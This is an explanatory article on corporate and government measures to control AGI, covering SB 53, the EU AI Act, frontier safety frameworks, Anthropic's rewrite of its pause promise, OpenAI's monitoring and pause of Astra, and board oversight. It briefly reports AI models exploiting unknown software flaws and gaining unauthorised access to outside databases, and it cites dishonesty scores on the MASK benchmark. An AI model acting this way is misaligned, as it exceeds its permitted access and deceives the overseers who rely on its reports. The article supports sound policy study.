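# Company and government measures to control AGI, and how well they work

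## What it means to control AGI by policy

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A small number of companies are trying to build it, and both they and several governments have adopted measures to keep that work safe. Some of these measures are public promises by companies. Others are laws that require companies to report what they are doing, and a few let officials take a model off the market. All of them apply to people and firms, with rules about who may build a system, which tests must come first and who must be told the results. Making the system itself behave as engineers intend is a separate, technical problem, though the policies exist largely because nobody has solved it.

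### Terms

Researchers do not agree on where AGI begins. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which 吴 (2026) discusses in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard at the abilities of a well-educated adult, across the whole range that psychologists test in people. Whether a system counts as AGI therefore depends on the definition used. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the systems researchers examined in 2025 fall short of the second standard, because they combined wide knowledge with serious gaps such as poor long-term memory. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford declared in 2023 that AGI was already here, while other pioneers of the field still deny it.

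The dispute over what counts as AGI became public in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither named a definition or a test. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft had once attached consequences to reaching AGI. According to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), it no longer did by the time of the launch, and Brockman called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept". If a law took effect when AGI arrived, the same dispute would end up in court. The American and European laws on advanced AI don't use the term and rely instead on quantities that officials can measure, such as computation and revenue.

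"Superintelligence" usually means an intellect beyond the best human minds, but a US federal document may now use "Super Intelligence" to refer to an ordinary chatbot. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had ordered agencies on 29 September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

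A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains such models. Which models count as frontier changes over time, so lawmakers have looked for a fixed threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP). The law places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025).

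Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for it: the system must be able to undermine human control, have a tendency to do so, and be deployed where it has the opportunity. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is, with some considering such scenarios implausible and others considering human extinction a possible outcome. Policy can limit opportunity most directly, because people decide whether a system can reach the internet, rent computers or work on the code of its successor.

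### Where a rule can apply

AI developers start by buying or renting chips. Training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of them for weeks or months, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing such a system at hundreds of millions of dollars. A government could use this dependence on chips to regulate developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes giving developers the newest chips, and permission to train risky models, only if they submit to oversight.

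The next stage is training. In pre-training, a model learns patterns from a very large body of text, images and other data. In post-training, developers refine it, for instance by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. A rule at this stage could require a risk assessment before training starts. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety procedures before training, as the law firm ZwillGen notes, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

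Once a model works, the company can use it internally, often for its own research, before anyone outside sees it. SB 53 regulates this stage lightly. Large developers must give the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

Many current duties begin when a developer releases a model to outsiders. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it "deploys" a new frontier model, which the statute defines as making it available to a third party. After release, customers use the model in ways that no tester anticipated. Rules for this last stage deal mainly with accidents and recalls. SB 53, for example, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, including one inside the company.

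In practice the stages overlap. Developers keep retraining and updating models that are already on sale, so a rule that takes effect at release must also define how large a change counts as a new model. Between the delivery of the chips and release, nearly everything happens on computers that the company owns or rents, where its own staff can see it.

### Promises, duties to disclose and powers to forbid

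The least binding policy measure is a promise, such as a safety framework in which a company announces which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's framework, for example, applies stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, to models that reach a given level of danger. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

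A duty to disclose requires a company to tell the public or the state what it is doing, without prescribing what it must do. Under SB 53, the standard example, a large developer must publish a safety framework that covers a list of topics, but the developer sets the thresholds and picks the safeguards. New York and Illinois now have laws built around the same elements (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

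An official with the power to forbid can overrule a company. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this as authority to require those steps, which is a stronger power than the word "request" suggests.

A law can also make a company's promises binding. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it has published. But the developer may still change the framework, and even weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

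### Five questions for any measure

Labels such as "voluntary" and "binding" omit many of the differences between a company's pledge, a state law and an international treaty. Asking the same five questions about each one shows those differences.

1. What triggers the duty? It may be an amount of computation, a company's revenue, a test result or an accident. If the trigger misses a dangerous model, the rest of the rule never comes into play.
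2. Who checks? The company may check itself, pay an outside evaluator or open its doors to a government body. California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, but their lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do and where they can go wrong, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).
3. Does it apply before release? A rule that starts with the first customer leaves out whatever the company did with the model until then.
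4. Can anyone order a stop? The technical means to shut a model down and the legal authority to demand it are different things. SB 1047 would have required the means. Critics called that technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, and the legislature left it out of SB 53, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* recounts.
5. What does a breach cost? A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can treat a small fine as one more expense. Lost contracts, lawsuits or public embarrassment may weigh more.

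### Compliance and risk

A measure can be effective in that companies comply with it or in that it reduces risk, and one can easily happen without the other. A developer that publishes a vague framework and follows it complies fully but may be no safer than before. Even the most careful developer in the industry could break the law by filing an incident report late.

Outsiders can study compliance by comparing the frameworks with the statute and looking for what is missing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues for rigorous public assessment of this kind, partly because it would show regulators where the law needs additions.

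A rule's effect on risk is much harder to study, because nobody sees what a company would have done without the rule. California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, although not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. A framework on a company's website in 2026 is therefore good evidence that the company complied, but weak evidence that the law changed anything. The law may have led the company to write a fuller document or kept it from quietly dropping the practice, but readers can't tell this from the framework alone. It is also hard to tell why several developers released models with extra protections in 2025, after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They may have been following their frameworks, afraid of lawsuits, or acting out of plain decency.

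The usual remedy, comparing firms under the rule with firms outside it, is difficult here because there are only a handful of frontier developers and they largely sell in the same markets. Counting disasters does not help much either. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent a year and a law halves it, the probability of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90 per cent without the law and 95 per cent with it, so an observer could learn almost nothing from a quiet decade about whether the law worked. Bengio and colleagues judge the evidence on real-world effectiveness to be limited, partly because of a lack of incident reporting and monitoring. The remaining evidence is indirect, such as a release that a company delayed or a fault that it found only because a rule required it to look.

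### Acting early or acting late

Governments have to decide how to regulate AI before the evidence is clear, which Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may lock in ineffective or even harmful rules, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to harm. The decision is harder because a major law typically takes years to draft and pass, while the best systems improve from month to month. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy, warns that strict rules in the UK alone could deprive its citizens of the benefits of AI without doing much about the global risk, while inaction would leave the country with few tools to defend them.

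A society cannot undo a loss of control over AGI, whereas a legislature can repeal a clumsy reporting rule, though not without some harm. This is a strong reason to act early, but only with rules that lower the risk, and these are hard to identify because there is little evidence.

Critics of current policy object first to how much control companies have over the rules. Most measures remain voluntary, while competition rewards speed, and even under a disclosure law the company still writes its own standards. Companies also influence the laws themselves. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that Californian legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the changes made to meet opponents' concerns, including the removal of independent audits that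 would have begun in 2030. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) objects that without such audits, enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. Newsom himself said that the bill "does a little, not enough".

Critics also object that the rules focus on products on the market. The European recall power, for example, does not apply to a company's best model if the company never sells it.

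Companies do not always push for weaker laws, which qualifies the charge that they write their own rules. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The request does not prove public spirit, since a large firm may have commercial reasons to want its rivals to bear costs that it already bears.

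Ziosi and colleagues (2026) give the fullest defence of the current approach in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that AI changes so quickly that premature rules risk entrenching bad policy. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, they say, the state should let companies design their own safeguards, make them disclose the evidence, check their claims and use what it learns to write better rules. The idea goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. Ziosi and colleagues think more steps should follow SB 53, and they want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. The pool of expertise they describe is small, and one of them has since joined Anthropic while another has joined the California office that receives the developers' reports.

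Companies know the most about their models, but this makes their claims harder for officials to check. An official who knows too little to write a safety standard will also struggle to tell whether a company's account of its own standard is true. SB 53 as passed relies more on trusting companies than on verifying what they say. Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) found that the law aligned only partially or vaguely with the ten governance principles the analysis used.

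The defence also depends on having time to gather evidence. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and the state's first summary of safety incidents under the law is not due until January 2027. Ziosi and colleagues write that in the first year after the law passed, AI models found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

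## Company safety frameworks and the promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since published their own, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research group GovAI. Three American states now require large developers to publish a framework.

Anthropic originally promised in its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), to stop if its safeguards were not ready. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, but nine months later it delayed training its next model anyway.

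### From a capability threshold to a decision

In a safety framework, a company describes how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the threat becomes serious. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, covers models that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. No test measures significant help directly, so staff have to judge it from indirect evidence.

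Companies then test the model on tasks related to the threat. The main difficulty is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. If testers prompt a model badly and it fails, it will look safer than it is. Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses that it admitted in October 2024, after its policy's first year. Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, and one round of testing had finished three days late. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It also extended the required interval between evaluations from three months to six.

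If the model reaches the threshold, or the company can't rule out that it has, stronger safeguards must be in place. For weapons, Anthropic uses its ASL-3 package, in which classifiers (smaller AI systems) screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic also controls who may be exempt from this screening, pays outsiders to find ways around it, and makes the model's weights (the numbers that constitute a trained model) harder to steal. A company can wrongly believe that such a safeguard is working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's reading of the company's own report, points out an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that Anthropic had not noticed earlier.

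The last step is deciding whether to go ahead. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. The board and a separate trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. The company needs their approval only when its case rests largely on the argument that rivals' models already pose the same risk.

Company staff choose the threats, set the thresholds, run most of the tests and decide whether to pause. Outsiders may comment at various points but can't stop the process.

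### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows the same sequence with a shorter list of dangers. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself, and sets two capability levels for each. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, and the framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI still has a written promise to pause, of the kind that Anthropic gave up.

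The value of the promise to pause depends on what counts as a "good enough" safeguard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique of the revision, praises the framework for covering misaligned models inside the company. But it objects that "the PF isn't much of a commitment", because the framework generally doesn't state how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. It also covers models that might resist human control. Before releasing a model that has reached one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. It extended this review to large-scale internal use of models with the most advanced AI research abilities.

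Anthropic's policy differs from both because it mainly requires a periodic judgement about the whole company. Every three to six months Anthropic must publish a report on the risks from all its public models and some internal ones. The policy also has no threshold for cyberattacks, the danger that made OpenAI slow down in the summer of 2026.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the company's response to this and to a recent security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant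 to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had cut risky research work off from the internet and now monitored all use of Astra that involved tools. If a likely breach of a critical security boundary sets off an alarm, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring requires roughly 20 per cent as much computation as the activity being monitored.

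OpenAI took these expensive measures while the model was still inside the company. But it continued some training and evaluation of Astra under the new controls, and did not explain how this was consistent with its framework's call for a halt. It wrote that Astra "may" have reached the Critical level, which leaves it debatable whether the halt applied. It also announced that it would revise the framework, and released the model the next month.

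All three companies have made some allowance for less careful rivals. OpenAI's framework lets it relax a safeguard if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, as long as OpenAI says so publicly and the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. Google DeepMind has written that the value of its security measures depends on other developers adopting them too. Anthropic went furthest and redesigned its whole policy to account for less careful rivals.

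### What Anthropic promised and what it removed

The first RSP sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required certain safeguards, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place before reaching the next level. Later editions, including the *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

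Even the first version of Anthropic's policy had a narrow exception. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. The second version, from October 2024, broadened the exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. This clause was in a footnote, and many readers still treated the promise to pause as unconditional.

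Anthropic also changed its requirements as it came closer to having to meet them. On 14 May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick to bypass the safeguards than from theft by one of a few employees. The argument is plausible, but a company will seldom need to pause if it can rewrite a requirement a week before it has to meet it.

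Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Williams and Freund compared it with its predecessor, and the main differences were these:

| Subject | Before 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training or deployment | No general promise to pause |
| Safeguards for future models | Specified up to two levels ahead | Specified for the next level only |
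| Security against theft by leading states | A requirement at higher levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Model able to do a junior researcher's work | Anthropic must argue that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Threshold removed |
| Weapons safeguards already in use (ASL-3) | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the junior-researcher threshold, but admitted that crossing it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. It removed the threshold two weeks later. However, it had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 also on 10 February.

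Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the promise to pause with two kinds of document. One of these, the risk report, describes the threats, the evidence about each model, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify continuing. Anthropic must state in the report when it considers a risk high in absolute terms, even if rivals add just as much. The section on misaligned models in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out a chain of claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. It also includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the assessment.

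The second new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals with dates. Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments but rather public goals" against which it will grade itself. It has met some of them, including one to build an internal method for defeating its own weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished this in October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 target. The goal was demanding and the result is useful, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and graded the result itself.

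An appendix keeps a conditional form of the old promise. If Anthropic has developed or is about to develop a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither case covers a close race with a careless rival, when keeping a promise to pause would set the company back most.

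Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews. In May, version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which is now met if a model can replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would otherwise recruit. Version 3.4, of 8 July, reduced the number of staff who must see the full risk report from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. It also requires the company to disclose each removal from the public version.

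### Why pausing alone looks like a losing move

Anthropic justified the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem, in which parties each act sensibly on their own but produce a result that none of them wants. Catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does. Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic made the change to prepare for this situation, which it concedes in the policy "has not yet arisen".

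A game with two companies illustrates the argument. Without knowing what the other will do, each company must choose whether to pause or continue. The numbers are invented, and higher numbers are better for the company that receives them.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | Company 3, rival 3 | Company 1, rival 4 |
| **Company continues** | Company 4, rival 1 | Company 2, rival 2 |

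If the rival pauses, the company gets 3 by pausing too and 4 by continuing. If the rival continues, the company gets 1 by pausing and 2 by continuing. The company therefore does better by continuing whatever the rival does, and the same is true for the rival. So both continue and get 2 each, although both would have got 3 if they had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and better intentions don't solve it unless they change the numbers.

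A penalty *p* for continuing reduces a company's payoff from that choice to 4 − *p* when the rival pauses and 2 − *p* when the rival continues. Pausing still brings 3 and 1. Without the penalty, continuing brings 1 more than pausing in either case, so pausing is better when *p* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 1.5, for example, a company gets 2.5 from continuing and 3 from pausing if its rival pauses, and 0.5 and 1 if its rival continues. Both companies then pause, and neither incurs the penalty.

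The penalty has to apply to both companies. If only one faces it, that company pauses and gets 1 while its rival continues and gets 4. Anthropic made essentially this complaint about its old policy. A public promise acts as a self-imposed penalty, since a company that breaks it loses trust, and Anthropic's rivals had not taken on an equal one. A company in this position should therefore want a law that binds everyone. Williams and Freund make this point against Anthropic, whose lobbying for stronger rules seemed to them to fall short of what its own reasoning called for.

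A promise to match the rival can also work. If one company pauses exactly when the other does, the other will pause, because each company gets 3 if both pause and 2 if neither does. Anthropic's conditional commitments resemble this arrangement, but they depend on knowing what competitors are doing, and the company admits it often won't know.

The argument is weaker than the game suggests because it assumes that a company would rather race than fall behind (in the table, 2 is better than 1). Someone who thinks a race is likely to end in catastrophe might value racing at 0, which makes pausing alone the better choice when the rival continues. The decision then depends on how much one company's pause would lower the total risk. If several rivals are close behind, a pause may lower the risk very little. A company with a long lead sets the pace for everyone and can lower the risk a good deal,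 which is presumably why Anthropic kept its promise for that case.

Critics of the rewrite reply that a promise that gives way under pressure was never a constraint, since nobody needs a promise to do what is already convenient. Williams and Freund report that some complained Anthropic had let its commitment appear more binding than it was. The game partly supports the critics, because a promise binds a company only if breaking it would hurt the company more than going on would help it. Anthropic judged in advance that keeping this promise might do it more harm than it could bear. By cancelling the promise before it fell due, the company also suffered less than if it had openly broken it.

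But the old policy did have some effect. Anthropic says it succeeded in forcing different parts of the company to work on safeguards they would otherwise have put off, and the ASL-3 protections took great effort to build. The threat of a pause seems to have made the company spend money on safeguards, but nobody found out whether it would have made the company pause.

Anthropic also thinks the threat gave the company a reason not to notice when it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would bring a very burdensome duty. Williams and Freund accept this. They first reacted negatively to the rewrite but now support it on balance, because they prefer honesty about constraints to "commitments that won't be followed in practice", and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without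 publishing anything comparable in exchange.

### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had decided on its own to delay training its next-generation model by at least six weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Anthropic planned to use the time to improve security around the model's weights and work on its alignment, and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). More than 100 employees were moving from model-building teams to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved.

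Amodei described the decision as proactive and denied that an incident had caused it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, but argues that the field must slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely. Anthropic will also test a 14-day wait before it uses a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

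The argument made in February implies that a company that pauses alone will lose by it. But Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is poor evidence about the long run, and six weeks may be too short for a rival to gain much. The shares had also been trading for less than a month, and there were rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, so investors may have been reacting to more than the delay. Still, this pause and OpenAI's in August suggest that a short pause harms a leading company less than that argument implies.

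These pauses don't show that either company would accept a long one. Each company chose when to stop and for how long, and can resume when it is satisfied with its own work. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails. Anthropic updated its policy page two days after the announcement, but version 3.4 remained the current policy (Anthropic, 2026), so the company had not restored its general promise to pause.

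### Who decides that a model has crossed the line

A framework takes effect only when the company concludes that a model has reached a threshold. The most important threshold for AGI covers AI that does AI research, and Anthropic has had trouble defining it. Version 3.0 of its framework set it at a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Version 3.1 clarified that this meant progress in AI itself, because doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the pace of progress.

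Version 3.4 gives the example of a normal year in which developers use three times as much computation and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Twice the rate of progress would mean two such gains in one year, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Anthropic counts the threshold as crossed only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. If AI merely keeps progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, that does not count, however great AI's contribution, because the threshold is meant to detect runaway improvement. A company could therefore hand over most of its research to AI and remain below the threshold.

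Outside reviewers have found Anthropic's judgements hard to confirm. Its February 2026 risk report rated the danger from automated research as very low, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this rating. METR reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

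The margin was very small. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated from the unpublished version of the same report that the company's figures implied 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

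METR had extensive access to private data, more than most outside reviewers get. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers saw much less than METR did. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but the public must still take the conclusion largely on trust.

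On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. It had not observed the doubling in its current models and judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner defends using forecasts, arguing that by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research that produced it is already over.

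It is unclear what the announcement obliges Anthropic to do. The company's plans for this stage include logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for threats from staff and AI systems. Its stricter duties apply to a "highly capable" model: to delay when the company has a clear lead, and to obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted report. Anthropic did not identify such a model in the filing. It wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

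xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set a numerical threshold for honesty, which leaves less room for interpretation than Anthropic's vague thresholds, but the number it chose was lenient. Under a rule adopted in August 2025, xAI would deploy a model if its rate of dishonesty was below 0.5 on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure will state things that contradict its own beliefs. Its model Grok 4 scored 0.43. In November 2025 xAI reported a rate of 0.49 for the reasoning version of its successor, Grok 4.1, and released it. The newer model was less honest by this measure but still met the rule.

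### How outsiders grade the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent. Almost no company stated in numbers how much risk it would accept or specified a capability level at which it would pause development.

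The scores date from before Anthropic's rewrite, and they measure what companies wrote, so a company can raise its score by adding a paragraph without changing what it does. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, tries to assess conduct as well. For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, a panel of experts graded eight companies in six areas, using public information and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic and OpenAI did best, each with a C+ overall. In the area covering plans for keeping control of AI at or above human level, no company got more than a D.

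## Boards, trustees and employees as a check inside the company

Safety frameworks leave the decision to pause with a company's executives, but directors can dismiss an executive, and employees can refuse to work or tell others what they know. At OpenAI, the board dismissed the chief executive in 2023, and some staff warned of weak monitoring before the incidents of 2026, but the executives prevailed both times.

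### What OpenAI's foundation can do

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory and later moved its commercial work into a subsidiary so that it could raise money. In October 2025 it restructured, after long negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26 per cent of the business, OpenAI Group. The foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them at any time. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. On safety and security, however, the terms agreed with the attorneys general allow directors to consider only the mission.

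The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which the computer scientist Zico Kolter chaired at the time of the restructuring, can order the company to add safeguards and can halt a release that the company's own rules would allow. The terms mention releases but not training runs. Since the committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, it could try to stop a run by calling the halt a safeguard, though executives might dispute that reading.

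When the restructuring took effect, everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the power to remove the company's directors lay largely with those same directors. Delaware's attorney general gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors who did not also sit on the company's board. It is hard to tell how often the committee has used its powers. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

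### What Anthropic's trust can do

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it has no non-profit parent. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects and removes most of the company's directors. The trustees choose their own successors.

The trust has no general power to block a release or a training run. Anthropic's share prospectus states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). A Wall Street Journal article published in German by Bilanz, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), says the trust can stop company decisions. The two accounts are consistent if the trust acts through its directors. Anthropic has to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable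 model, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops. Except in the narrow case where the company's safety framework requires their approval, the trustees could stop a training run only by persuading their directors to overrule the chief executive, or by replacing them with directors who would.

In the autumn of 2026 the trust lacked a working majority on the board. One of its four directors had resigned in May, and loops notes that the trustees had still not filled the seat by 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The chief executive normally broke ties, so with the support of the other two shareholder directors, Dario Amodei could have outvoted the trust's three directors.

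Anthropic's founders gained more formal power when the company listed its shares in November. Founder LLC, which they own together, holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters and has the main say over the board seats that the trust does not fill, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The board also has a safety and risk committee, a type of body that also appears in the White House Accord. Its two members at the time of the filing were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

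Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust. There is a reasonable case for this provision, since trustees who answer to nobody could also make a disastrous mistake. But it makes the trust weakest when the founders and staff agree with each other, as they did when OpenAI's directors faced them in 2023.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

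On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed Greg Brockman as chairman. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. The board did not need anyone's permission, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

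By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman. Many employees had money at stake because OpenAI was arranging a sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had voted against him left the board.

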